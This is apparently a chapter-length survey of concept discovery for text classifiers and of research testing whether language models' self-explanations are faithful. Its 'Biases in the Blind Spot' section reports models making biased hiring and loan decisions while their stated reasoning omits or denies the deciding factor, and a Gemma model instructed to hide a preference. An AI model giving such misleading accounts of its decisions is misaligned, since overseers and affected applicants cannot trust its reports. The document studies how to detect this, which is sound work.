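A list of concepts with little redundancy can still predict poorly. After reading a sample of exchanges, GPT-5.4 named 42 features that overlapped little, but these predicted the more persuasive of two replies in only 59.9% of cases. The 16 features named without any data reached 61.3%, and word counts reached 59.3%. Much of the variety was evidently irrelevant to persuasion, so a selection procedure has to check for both redundancy and predictive value.

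### LLM-assisted Feature Discovery

*Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026) also checks that concepts are clear. Its method, LLM-assisted Feature Discovery (LFD), requires that annotators who have only a concept's definition mark texts alike, and that the concept not restate the label.

The search starts with random groups of texts from the two classes, which usually yield the first one to three concepts. After that, the proposer receives pairs of moderately similar texts with opposite labels. For example, two of the reviews in the earlier prompt mention a long running time, but one reviewer regrets the time spent and the other wanted more. The similarity makes it easier for the proposer to name the detail that separates the texts. Wang and colleagues avoid the most similar pairs, which differ only by accident,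 and the least similar, which differ in almost every way. They also ask the proposer for kinds of text that the accepted concepts don't yet cover.

Proposals are either lexical or semantic. A lexical proposal is a rule about the surface of the text, such as "contains a final game score", with a search pattern that a computer can run. A semantic proposal is a step-by-step reading procedure, for example to check whether a text "invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative". Both forms exclude bare questions like "is the text aggressive?", which each annotator would answer by their own standard.

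Next comes the test of clarity. One model, GPT-4o mini, marks the texts for the concept. A second model from another developer, DeepSeek, marks them again from the definition alone, without access to the first set of marks. If Cohen's kappa between the two is below 0.70, Wang and colleagues discard the concept, however well it predicts the class. (The proposer, a Grok model, comes from a third developer.)

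A concept that passes is added to the list only if combining it with the concepts already accepted improves predictions on held-out texts by more than a set margin. In the film example, the concept of a better pastime would fail this test and the concept of dialogue would pass. The search ends when no candidate improves predictions by more than the margin. A final pruning step deletes every concept whose removal leaves the accuracy unchanged, since a broad concept accepted early may become unnecessary once several narrower ones have been added.

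The method has an optional limit on the correlation between a concept's marks and the class labels, meant to exclude concepts that paraphrase a label. Wang and colleagues switched this limit off in their experiments to see whether the rest of the procedure was enough. They argue that residual gain helps, but it only blocks a second paraphrase after a first has been accepted. They also argue that vague paraphrases such as "is the tone ironic?" fail the kappa test because models disagree on borderline texts, but a clear paraphrase such as "is about sport" would pass because any two annotators would agree on it. The matched pairs probably exclude most label paraphrases. No accepted concept had a correlation above 0.59 with the labels, which here came from the datasets and not from a target model.

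### What a kappa of 0.70 guarantees

Wang and colleagues also derive a limit on annotation errors from the kappa threshold. Suppose that every text has a correct mark for the concept and that each annotator gets a fraction $\eta$ of the marks wrong. The derivation assumes that

- an annotator is as likely to miss the concept as to see it where it is absent,
- both annotators have the same error rate, and
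- their errors are independent of each other.

Take a concept that is present in half the texts. The annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the observed agreement is $p_o = (1-\eta)^2 + \eta^2$. The agreement expected by chance is $p_e = \tfrac12$. Therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - \tfrac12}{\tfrac12} = 1 - 4\eta + 4\eta^2 = (1-2\eta)^2, \qquad \eta = \frac{1-\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}.$$

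A kappa of at least 0.70 then means that $\eta$ is at most about 0.08, or one wrong mark in twelve. The same threshold is stricter for concepts that are rarer or more common, so the limit of 0.08 holds at any frequency. For a concept in a tenth of the texts, a kappa of 0.70 requires an error rate of at most about 3.5%.

Learning theory gives an upper bound on how far a classifier trained on the marks falls short of the best one of its type, and the bound shrinks as the number of texts grows. Noise in the marks multiplies this bound by $1/(1-2\eta)$, which equals $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$. The factor is about 1.20 at the threshold, so the bound, not the error rate itself, grows by up to 20%. The factor comes from work on wrong class labels, whereas here the mistakes are in the concepts. Wang and colleagues call their result stylized and say that it covers concepts one at a time, without a tight bound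 for the full classifier.

The assumption of independent errors is the weakest. If two models always make the same mistakes, their kappa is 1, no matter how often they are wrong. Wang and colleagues checked for shared mistakes by comparing agreement between the two models with agreement between human raters on five semantic concepts for recognising science and technology news. The average kappa was 0.75 for the models and 0.39 for the human raters. If shared mistakes explain the gap, the factor is between 1.30 and 1.45 instead of 1.20. But five concepts are very few, and careless raters would also lower the human figure. There was no such gap for the concepts of the Text Bottleneck Model, which in its original version uses GPT-4 to generate concepts from a classifier's errors.

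Research on other tasks suggests that models may share mistakes, so a second annotator from another developer is a weaker safeguard than it looks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65, and it was not clearly different for models from the same company. Some of this correlation may reflect oddities in the human ratings, since every model was compared with the same ones. On multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models did so more often. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for rough numerical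 estimates. Errors on the same questions had a correlation of roughly 0.65 between models, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

### Accuracy on ten tasks

Wang and colleagues compared LFD with the Text Bottleneck Model on ten yes-or-no tasks with 1,000 texts each. The last column of the table shows results for a classifier that uses embeddings, which represent each text as 3,072 numbers that people can't interpret. Random guessing would score 50%.

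| Task | LFD (number of concepts) | Text Bottleneck Model (number of concepts) | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement wording | 66.5% (22) | 54.0% (9) | 63.0% |
| Loan applications | 77.5% (3) | 70.0% (6) | 79.0% |
| Science and technology news | 85.5% (26) | 83.5% (9) | 89.5% |
| Gaslighting | 60.5% (17) | 53.0% (6) | 63.0% |
| Consumer finance complaints | 56.5% (21) | 55.0% (5) | 60.0% |
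| Sports news | 88.5% (33) | 98.0% (2) | 98.0% |
| World news | 81.0% (23) | 83.0% (4) | 90.5% |
| Business news | 75.0% (20) | 79.5% (6) | 85.5% |
| Sarcasm | 57.5% (15) | 70.5% (6) | 68.0% |
| Deceptive reviews | 60.0% (22) | 60.5% (9) | 86.0% |
| Average | 70.8% | 70.7% | 78.2% |

The two concept methods tie on average and win five tasks each. All the figures are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 test texts per task, so gaps of two or three points mean little. Wang and colleagues also didn't repeat the search for concepts, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs.

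The Text Bottleneck Model's biggest wins come from broad concepts that nearly determine the label by themselves. "Mention of athlete or sports team" alone identifies sports news with 97.2% accuracy, and its scores correlate with the labels at 0.94. "Mock sincerity" alone reaches 71.3% on sarcasm, slightly more than all six of the model's concepts together. LFD used many narrow features, and with 33 of them it was still almost ten points behind the Text Bottleneck Model on sports news.

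Concepts that people can name trailed the embedding most on deceptive reviews, where both methods were about 26 points behind it. LFD also did little better than guessing on sarcasm, and it trailed the embedding by about ten points on sports, world and business news. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures on sarcasm and deception to signal that lies in context, tone and combinations of cues. This explanation is convincing for sarcasm but less so for deceptive reviews, where a regression on just 22 single words reached 74.0%. Some of the signal there was in individual words, and neither proposer turned it into a concept.

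### The audit with human raters

Of the 232 people Wang and colleagues recruited to check the concepts, 38 rated how much each concept gives away the answer, from 1 (restates it) to 5 (independent of it). LFD's concepts scored higher than the Text Bottleneck Model's on all ten tasks. For sarcasm, four of the Text Bottleneck Model's six concepts were rated 1, including "mock sincerity" and "subtle irony". The automatic check missed these paraphrases because it flags only concepts whose correlation with the labels is above 0.60, and none of the six exceeded that.

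The other 194 raters applied the definitions to 25 texts per concept on two tasks. Their average kappa for LFD was 0.69 on sarcasm and 0.68 on science and technology news, compared with 0.27 and 0.45 for the Text Bottleneck Model. But these averages include lexical rules, which leave little to disagree about. For the five semantic concepts on science and technology news, the human kappa was 0.39, no better than the Text Bottleneck Model's 0.45. In this small sample, LFD seems to gain clarity more by choosing simpler concepts than by defining difficult ones better. LFD costs 5 to 15 dollars and takes 3 to 10 hours per 1,000 texts, while the Text Bottleneck Model costs 1 to 2 dollars.

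### Bayesian selection

LFD returns a single list and gives no sense of how easily another list could have come out. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, treat the list itself as uncertain. Their method, BC-LLM, predicts the class from a fixed number $K$ of concepts by logistic regression:

$$P(Y=1\mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\,\phi_k(x)\Big).$$

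Here $\phi_k(x)$ is 1 if text $x$ has concept $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\theta_k$ is the weight of that concept, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The algorithm aims to estimate the posterior distribution over concept sets, which is the probability of each set given the texts and their labels. Since nobody can list all possible concepts, the algorithm moves from one set to another and records the sets it passes through.

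Each step replaces at most one concept. The algorithm removes one concept and randomly splits the texts in half. A language model has already reduced each text to short phrases. A regression on the first half finds the phrases that predict the class beyond what the remaining concepts explain. The language model reads the most predictive phrases and proposes ten replacement concepts. If the phrases include "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury", it might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?" The prompt rules out questions whose answer would be yes for almost every text, and concepts likely to agree with an existing one on more than 95% of texts. The model then labels every text for each of the ten candidates.

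The second half of the texts decides whether a candidate gets in. In the version with one candidate, the probability of accepting it is

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(\text{labels in half 2}\mid \text{labels in half 1, new set})}{p(\text{labels in half 2}\mid \text{labels in half 1, old set})}\right\}.$$

If the new set makes the labels in the second half more probable, it always replaces the old one. If it makes them a quarter as probable, it has a one in four chance of replacing the old one. The algorithm sometimes accepts a worse set so that it visits each set roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

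Splitting the texts in half addresses the problem of models that rely on prior assumptions when proposing concepts. A model that proposes concepts without seeing any data will mostly produce irrelevant ones, which the algorithm then has to spend time rejecting. If the model sees all the data and its proposals are treated as draws from the posterior, the formula accepts every proposal, so the model's mistakes go uncorrected. With the split, the model proposes concepts based on half of the texts, and those concepts are then tested on the other half.

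Feng, Kothari and colleagues used the method to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. They started from an existing model based on laboratory values and added four concepts from the notes of 1,000 patients. "History of drug use" appeared in 76% of the sampled sets, "complex medical history" in 59%, "hypertension" in 47% and "uncontrolled diabetes" in 41%. These percentages are useful because they show which concepts nearly every good set contains and which can be left out. They are coarse, because the researchers keep only the last 20 or so sets, and they understate concepts with several wordings. For example, "substance dependence" appeared in 6% of the sets, and a reader interested in drug problems would have to consider it together with "history of drug use".

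The ability to replace concepts also mattered in a simulation. The simulated outcomes depended on five facts in patients' notes: alcohol use, smoking, recreational drug use, unemployment and retirement. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcomes as well as a model given the true concepts. A method that added concepts based on misclassified examples, much as the Text Bottleneck Model does, had more trouble finding those concepts. It used only a few errors at a time and couldn't revise earlier choices.

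### Why there may be no single best set

Feng, Kothari and colleagues prove that, with enough data, BC-LLM settles on the best concepts even if the language model's initial expectations are poor. The proof assumes that one set of concepts, in any order, predicts better than all others by some fixed margin. It also assumes that the language model proposes the right concepts often enough. Their simulation casts doubt on the first assumption. Even with 800 notes, the sampled sets contained several versions of the smoking concept that fit the data almost equally well. If "smokes at present" and "has a history of smoking" apply to almost the same patients, they predict about equally well.

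Concepts that aren't synonyms can also stand in for each other. Statisticians use the term Rashomon set for the collection of models that perform about equally well, meaning those whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of a good reference model. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained ten such models to recognise animals in photographs, with a penalty for resembling one another. All ten stayed within about 1.5 points of the reference in accuracy. Their lists of the ten most important concepts contained 59 different concepts in total, compared with the 10 there would have been if the lists were identical. To recognise a beaver, one model relied mostly on the absence of traits such as stripes and flying, while another used chewing teeth and small size. The penalty encouraged this variety, but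 models that differed only in their random starting values still used 43 concepts.

There is less evidence for text, but it also suggests that different sets of concepts can give similar accuracy. On science and technology news, 26 narrow LFD concepts and nine broad ones from the Text Bottleneck Model gave nearly the same accuracy. *Concepts in Motion* (2025), a study of video classification, gave GPT-5 the same prompt five times. The resulting lists of concepts differed in length and content, but accuracy changed only moderately.

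Small test sets make the problem worse. Thirty candidates allow 142,506 sets of five. An accuracy of 78% measured on 200 reviews has a standard error of about three points, so many of those sets may be impossible to tell apart by accuracy. More reviews would break some of the ties, but not those between concepts that nearly always occur together. It is therefore better to repeat the whole search on different samples, group the interchangeable concepts and report how often the search selects each group. Without these repeats, a difference between two models' concept sets could be due to variation between runs.

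Accuracy also doesn't reliably show which of two overlapping concepts a model responds to. In the film example, "wasted time" was chosen over "better pastime" because of the seven reviews that complain of wasted time without naming a pastime. If the target model had labelled two more of these seven positive, "better pastime" would have ranked first and "wasted time" might have been dropped. Finding out which concept changes the label requires reviews that differ in one concept and match in the other, and a natural sample may contain hardly any.

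## Do the concepts a model names drive its classifications?

Researchers have tested whether the concepts a model names affect its classifications by changing the text, the weight the model gives to each reason, or the model's activations, and observing how its answers changed. The match between the concepts a model names and those that affect its answers ranges from poor to fairly good, largely because the tests measure different things.

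### Why a model's reasons might be wrong

A self-explanation is a model's account of its own answer in ordinary language. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that self-explanations are highly plausible but of doubtful faithfulness, for three reasons:

- A model has no access to the process behind its answer. It generates the explanation in the same way as the label, without any information about how the label came about.
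- The explanation isn't separate from the decision. A request for reasons can itself change the answer.
- Models can give coherent reasons for wrong answers, partly because they tend to agree with the user. People often find such reasons persuasive.

The claim about access is too strong for an explanation that follows the label in the same conversation. A language model computes each new token from stored vectors for the earlier ones, so the explanation can draw on some of the processing behind the label. The claim fits concept sets better, because the model names those in a fresh prompt. Even then, the model can name the right concepts by accident, if it repeats common opinion about bad reviews and its classifications happen to depend on the same things as most people's. So the argument is a good reason to test named concepts, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

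### Removing what the model names

The most direct test removes what the model named and asks for the label again. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) applied this test to single words. A model labelled a text and then named the most important word in it. The researchers masked that word and had the model label the text again in a new session. They counted the explanation as faithful if the label changed.

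The experiments used two older open models, Tulu-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to classify sentiment, news topics and whether one sentence follows from another. Masking the word the model named changed its label in only 12% to 25% of cases. In other versions, the model masked a word itself or rewrote the text to change its own label, and the scores ranged from 5% to 32%.

These scores are low partly because masking a single word usually doesn't change the label. To build training data, Doi and colleagues also masked every word in turn and noted which one lowered the label's probability most. On 1,000 sentiment examples, masking that word changed the label 34% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. Masking the words the models named changed it 12% and 13% of the time, less than half of roughly the best possible score.

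Training the models on the words found by this search raised the sentiment scores from 12% to 30% and from 14% to 26%. Training on the correct labels instead had almost no effect. Models can evidently learn to name better words, but it's unclear whether they learn to report on their own processing or just learn which kinds of words usually matter.

### One concept that passes and one that fails

A concept has no fixed wording to mask, so the researcher has to rewrite the passage that expresses it.

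Suppose a target model names two concepts for its negative reviews, "says the film wasted the viewer's time" and "complains about the dialogue". Both were informative about its labels in the earlier example of 200 reviews. This review contains both:

> The photography is handsome and the cast work hard. The dialogue sounds like a washing machine manual, and I want those two and a half hours back.

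The researcher prepares three edits and reads off the log-odds of "negative" after each (above zero, the label is "negative"):

| Edit | New wording | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.2 |
| Complaint about time removed | "and it runs for two and a half hours" | −0.7 |
| Complaint about dialogue removed | "The dialogue is mostly in Danish" | 1.0 |
| Neutral rewording | "The photography is handsome and the actors work hard" | 0.9 |

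Removing the complaint about time flips the label, but removing the complaint about dialogue moves the log-odds by 0.2, less than the 0.3 caused by a rewording that should make no difference.

One review proves little, so the researcher repeats the edits on 100 reviews that contain both complaints. Say that removing the complaint about time changes 30 labels from negative to positive and 4 from positive to negative, while removing the complaint about dialogue changes 7 and 5. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired answers, ignores the labels that stay the same. It asks whether the changes go in one direction more often than chance would explain:

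$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of changes in each direction. For wasted time this gives $(30-4)^2/34 \approx 19.9$, and for dialogue $(7-5)^2/12 \approx 0.3$. The usual threshold is 3.84, so the first concept passes and the second fails.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the complaint about dialogue has no effect on the label, though. All 100 of these reviews also mention wasted time, which may be enough by itself for a negative label. Before dropping the concept, the researcher should remove the complaint about dialogue from reviews that don't mention wasted time.

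### Concepts that change decisions but go unnamed

The test can also find concepts that the model didn't name. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this search and tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on decisions about whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student.

A separate language model first reads 30 of the applications, without seeing the target model's answers, and proposes concepts that might affect the decision. For each concept, it also writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it. The method then produces two versions of each application, one with more of the concept and one with less, and the target model reasons about each version before deciding. McNemar's test shows whether the concept shifts the decisions, with a threshold that gets stricter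 as the number of concepts tested grows. Another model reads the target model's reasoning wherever the two decisions differ. If the reasoning cites the concept in more than 30% of these cases, the method discards the concept, because the aim is to find concepts the reasoning doesn't mention.

Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair, the applications were identical except for a sentence about religion. Claude rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Both explanations are plausible, but the ratio can't explain why the decisions differed.

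In hiring, five of the seven models favoured female candidates by about 3 to 5 points without citing gender. Both Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured loan applicants with better English by 2 to 5 points. The models did name some concepts that changed their decisions, such as international experience. The method discards these concepts, so its results show that a list of named concepts can be incomplete, but not how many named concepts affect decisions.

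These models wrote out their reasoning before they decided, but it still left out concepts that affected their decisions. Writing out the reasoning probably still influenced the decisions. The effects in hiring were about half the size of those in earlier work on the same résumés, and Arcuschin and colleagues consider this consistent with a finding that reasoning reduces such biases.

The method seems to detect hidden preferences. When the researchers instructed a Gemma model to apply a preference and hide it, the method found it in 85% of cases. When they instructed the model to state the preference, the method never reported it as hidden.

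The method counts a concept as named even when the model mentions it only to call it irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast often did this with an applicant's background in loan decisions, which is one reason it had so few unnamed concepts. But an explanation that denies a concept's influence is hardly faithful if the concept then changes the decision.

### What else an edit changes

Edit tests can be hard to interpret because rewriting a sentence nearly always changes more than one thing. Removing the complaint about time from the film review also reduces the number of complaints, so the model might be responding to that instead. The dialogue edit helps to rule this out, because it also removes a complaint and hardly changes the log-odds. But the replacement wording, "mostly in Danish", could have its own effect if the model associates foreign films with good reviews. It's therefore safer to try several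 replacements and check whether they change the log-odds by similar amounts.

Edits to applications have similar problems. Changing a first name to suggest a different gender can also suggest a different age or social class. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model look for such side effects, and it rejected 42% of the candidate concepts. Its ratings were within one point of human ratings 80% of the time, so some flawed edits probably got through. Some edits that were merely odd also got through, including one that produced a loan applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation.

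Herrewijnen and colleagues raise further objections to edit tests. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and even a missing comma may affect a model's output. The model may refuse the task if the edited text is unnatural. It may also keep predicting a sentiment after the edits remove every word that expresses one, because it relies on what it learned in training. If a language model writes the edits, they may contain patterns that affect the target model's output.

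Most of these are reasons to test more carefully. Repeated runs and neutral rewordings show how much the label varies when the text's meaning stays the same. Comparing two rewritten versions, as Arcuschin and colleagues do, is better than comparing an original with a rewrite, because both versions then carry traces of machine writing. An annotator can also mark every other concept on the list before and after the edit to check that only the intended one has changed.

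Label paraphrases pass the edit test easily, however carefully the text is edited, but they remain uninformative. Removing "has a negative tone" from a negative review turns it into a different kind of review, so any competent classifier will assign it a different label.

### Predicting the answer to a similar case

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that most edit tests change one concept at a time, while models may respond to combinations of concepts. They instead test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

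They converted tables of data into short descriptions, for example of a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may leave the company. A model answers a yes-or-no question about one description and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then sees a similar description from the same dataset, which usually differs in one or two features, and guesses how the first model will answer. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the share of correct guesses, the score is

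$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

NSG, or normalized simulatability gain, is the net share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes. If the predictor is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. They helped most with predicting diabetes (42.8% on average) and least with moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit (6.0%). Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the remaining errors. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always guessed the model's most common answer would have scored 77.8%, while the explanations scored 35.6%.

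To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
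| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models explained themselves better than others explained them. In most families this may be because they could refer to their own written reasoning, but the Gemma models, which don't produce any, still had a small advantage. This is evidence that models have some access to what produced their answers. But the advantage is only 2 to 4 points, and about nine tenths of the benefit came from things an outsider could have written. Most of what a model says about its reasons seems to be what any capable model would say about that answer, and it's useful because it's often true.

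In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all the predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

Most of these failures did not involve sensitive topics. In predicting income, explanations were more often misleading when the second case differed in education or occupation, but not when it differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble describing how they used the most relevant features, not that they were hiding a bias. This is compatible with the unmentioned preferences in hiring and lending, because an effect of three or four points changes so few answers that it would barely affect a measure of overall predictability.

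A good score doesn't show that every concept a model names affects its answers, because the score is for the whole explanation. An explanation that names four features may still help the predictor if only one of them affects the answers. The descriptions were also easy to test this way because they contain little besides the listed features, whereas two film reviews that differ in whether they complain of wasted time will usually differ in many other ways.

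### Changing the weights a model reports

A model can be asked how much each of its reasons counted. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, tested whether these self-reported weights have anything to do with the model's predictions. The model classifies a text, gives a probability for its answer and lists its reasons with a weight for each. The researchers condense the reasons to five and change each weight $w_i$ slightly at random. They then give the new weights back to the model with the same text and ask for a new probability. After many rounds they fit a surrogate model, which is a weighted sum:

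$$\hat{p} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \beta_i w_i.$$

A large $\beta_i$ means that the probability moves a lot when the weight of reason $i$ changes. On film reviews, this formula accounted for 42% of the variation in probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini, 30% for Mistral Large, and 26% each for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On two datasets about harmful or hateful text, it accounted for 16% to 38%. The figures may be low partly because a probability near 0 or 1 has little room to move. The formula fitted better where the model was unsure.

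It's hard to treat these figures as evidence of which concepts drive the classifications, because giving a model a new weight is in effect an instruction. A model told that the acting now counts for more may raise or lower its probability accordingly, even if the acting didn't influence its original answer. Chen, Ko and colleagues say they test only whether the predictions vary consistently with the reasons, not whether the reasons are causally correct.

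They also checked the formula on rewritten texts. A language model rewrote each text to reflect the changed weights, and the target model then classified the new version and reported its reasons and weights again. The formula predicted the new probability from those weights with smaller errors than a constant guess. This is closer to an edit test, but the edits were imprecise. In their example, "thoroughly uninteresting" became "somewhat engaging", which changes the reviewer's verdict along with the reason. Because the model reported both the weights and the probability for the new text, the result mainly shows that its reports are consistent with each other.

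### Erasing a concept inside the model

Another approach leaves the text alone and removes the concept from the model's activations. In the version that Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, use for classification, a language model first picks out the concepts mentioned in a self-explanation, choosing from a fixed list. For each concept, the researchers average the target model's activation vectors over texts that contain it, do the same for texts that don't, and take the difference. This difference, $v$, serves as the direction of the concept. While the model classifies a text, they subtract some of it from the activation vector $h$ at the last token:

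$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda v, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

They increase $\lambda$ in steps and fit a straight line to the probability of the predicted class. If the line has no statistically significant slope, the concept counts as unimportant. The faithfulness of an explanation is the share of its concepts that count as important. The table gives the averages for news topics and legal documents.

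| Model | News, correct labels | News, wrong labels | Legal documents, correct labels | Legal documents, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 54.6% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 96.0% | 92.3% | 56.0% | 58.3% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 74.0% | 72.4% | 53.0% | 31.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.6% | 84.1% | 94.8% | 84.4% |

When the label was correct, on average more than half of the named concepts affected the classification, and in the best cases nearly all of them did. Explanations for wrong labels were usually less faithful. Some confused neighbouring classes, for example by citing business concepts for an article the model had labelled as world news. Larger models didn't reliably give more faithful explanations.

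These scores are probably favourable to the models. Bhan and colleagues only used texts whose concepts they could detect as directions in at least one layer, which excludes anything the model represents in a more complicated way. A significant slope can also be a small one, so a concept may pass without coming near to changing the label. And the direction has the same problem as a careless edit. If two complaints tend to occur together, the difference between the averages contains some of both, and subtracting it removes some of both. A high score would be most convincing if concepts that the model hadn't named failed the same test. (Searching the activations for concepts that nobody has named is a different task.)

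### Naming what separates two classes

The tests so far concern reasons for a single answer, whereas a concept set describes whole classes. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), a study of how people and language models understand emotions, comes closer to testing claims about classes. It used 270 everyday scenarios for 15 emotions, such as guilt, pride and boredom. Eight models and 72 people rated the scenarios, as if they were in them, on 17 dimensions, including how pleasant the situation was and who was responsible for it.

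For 90 pairs of emotions, the participants and models also rated how strongly each of the 17 dimensions distinguishes the two emotions. The researchers then trained a classifier for each pair to tell the emotions apart from the scenario ratings. They ranked the dimensions by how much the classifier relied on them, and correlated this ranking with the stated ranking. The average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.43 for the eight models, and 0.04 for people. A simpler measure, based on how much the scenario ratings for the two emotions overlap, gave 0.24 to 0.55 for the models and 0.06 for people.

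The researchers claim only that emotion concepts are more determinate in models than in people, which doesn't show that models understand themselves better than people do. They don't explain the low human figure, which may reflect limited introspection about emotional judgements. Noisier human ratings don't seem to explain the difference. When the researchers added the same amount of noise to the models' scenario ratings, at least 84% of the gap remained on the simpler measure.

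The study also doesn't show that the named dimensions drive a classification. The prompt for each scenario stated the emotion, so a model could have based its ratings on a general idea of guilt and then used the same idea to describe how guilt differs from pride. The two sets of answers would agree even if the model made little use of the scenarios. GPT-4o's account of good slogans has the same problem, since it hardly changed when the labels were swapped.

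### How much weight each result deserves

Masking a named word changed the label in as few as 12% of cases, whereas erasing a named concept had an effect in up to 96%. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the first test counts only label changes caused by masking a single word, while the second counts any measurable shift in probability. The models and tasks also differed, so averaging the two figures would make no sense.

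A careful edit test is the most direct evidence of whether a concept drives the labels, because it measures how the label responds to changes in the text and doesn't rely on the model's self-reports. The self-reported weights and the ratings of emotions are weaker evidence. Both compare one of the model's statements with another, so a model with a consistent but mistaken account of itself would do well on them. Prediction tests fall in between, because they compare explanations with behaviour but don't show which part of an explanation was useful.

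A list of concepts may leave out something that matters even if every concept on it passes an edit test. The hiring and loan results suggest this is likely wherever a model has a weak preference that it doesn't normally mention. So it makes sense to also test concepts from other sources, such as those another model proposed for the same texts.

The edits also have to cover many texts, because a concept set describes a model's behaviour on a whole dataset. An average effect can hide differences between texts, so researchers should also report the share of labels that changed. The tests have to be repeated for every model. Two models may both name complaints about wasted time as what separates bad reviews from good ones, even though removing those complaints changes only one model's labels.

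## What do concepts found in a model's activations show that its answers do not?

A model's classifications can depend on details that neither a person nor the model would mention when explaining them. Le Bail and colleagues give an example from AG News, a dataset of news items sorted into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. One item reports that Lithuania beat the United States at Olympic basketball. Pythia-1B, a small open model fine-tuned for the task, labelled it World. Three activation concepts were active for this item. Two were associated with Sports, but the third was associated with World and responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the marker of a news agency. A model asked to explain the label would more likely mention the countries or the Olympics.

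The marker may not influence the label. The researchers linked it to the concept with a gradient-based method that they call noisy, and they don't report whether deleting the marker changes the label. Still, the example shows the appeal of looking for concepts in activations. Researchers record the vectors a model computes while it classifies texts, search them for recurring directions or groups, and only then describe what they find in words.

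### How ClassifSAE works

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on the vectors of every token in a large, varied collection of text. Le Bail and colleagues' method, ClassifSAE, uses only the texts of the classification task and takes one vector from each. In models that generate text, it takes the second-to-last layer's output at the token just before the label. In encoders such as BERT, it takes the last layer's output at a special classification token.

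The SAE converts this vector $h$ into a list $z$ of feature activations, which is twice as long as $h$. It keeps the ten largest activations, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \text{Top}_{10}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. A plain SAE learns whatever features help to rebuild the vector, and many of these have nothing to do with the class. So Le Bail and colleagues reserve 20 features and, during the same training, fit a linear classifier that has to predict the label from those 20 alone. The labels are the model's own predictions, not the true ones. A third term in the training penalises any feature that is active in more than a tenth of the texts in a batch, because some features otherwise respond to most of the dataset and largely duplicate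 one another. The full objective is

$$L = 0.01\,L_{\text{rebuild}} + 1.00\,L_{\text{class}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{rate}}.$$

After training, the researchers keep only the 20 reserved features, which are the concepts. They gave every competing method the same limit to make the comparison fair, and used it for tasks with two classes and tasks with four, so the number doesn't show how many concepts a model has. Training also rewards the features for separating the model's classes, so it is not a discovery that they do.

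### Measuring completeness, effect and coherence

Le Bail and colleagues use three measures, including completeness and causal effect. Completeness is the share of texts that keep their label when the model finishes its computation from $\hat h$, which is rebuilt from the 20 concepts, instead of from $h$. Causal effect is the share of texts whose label changes when a concept is switched off, counting only texts in which that concept was active.

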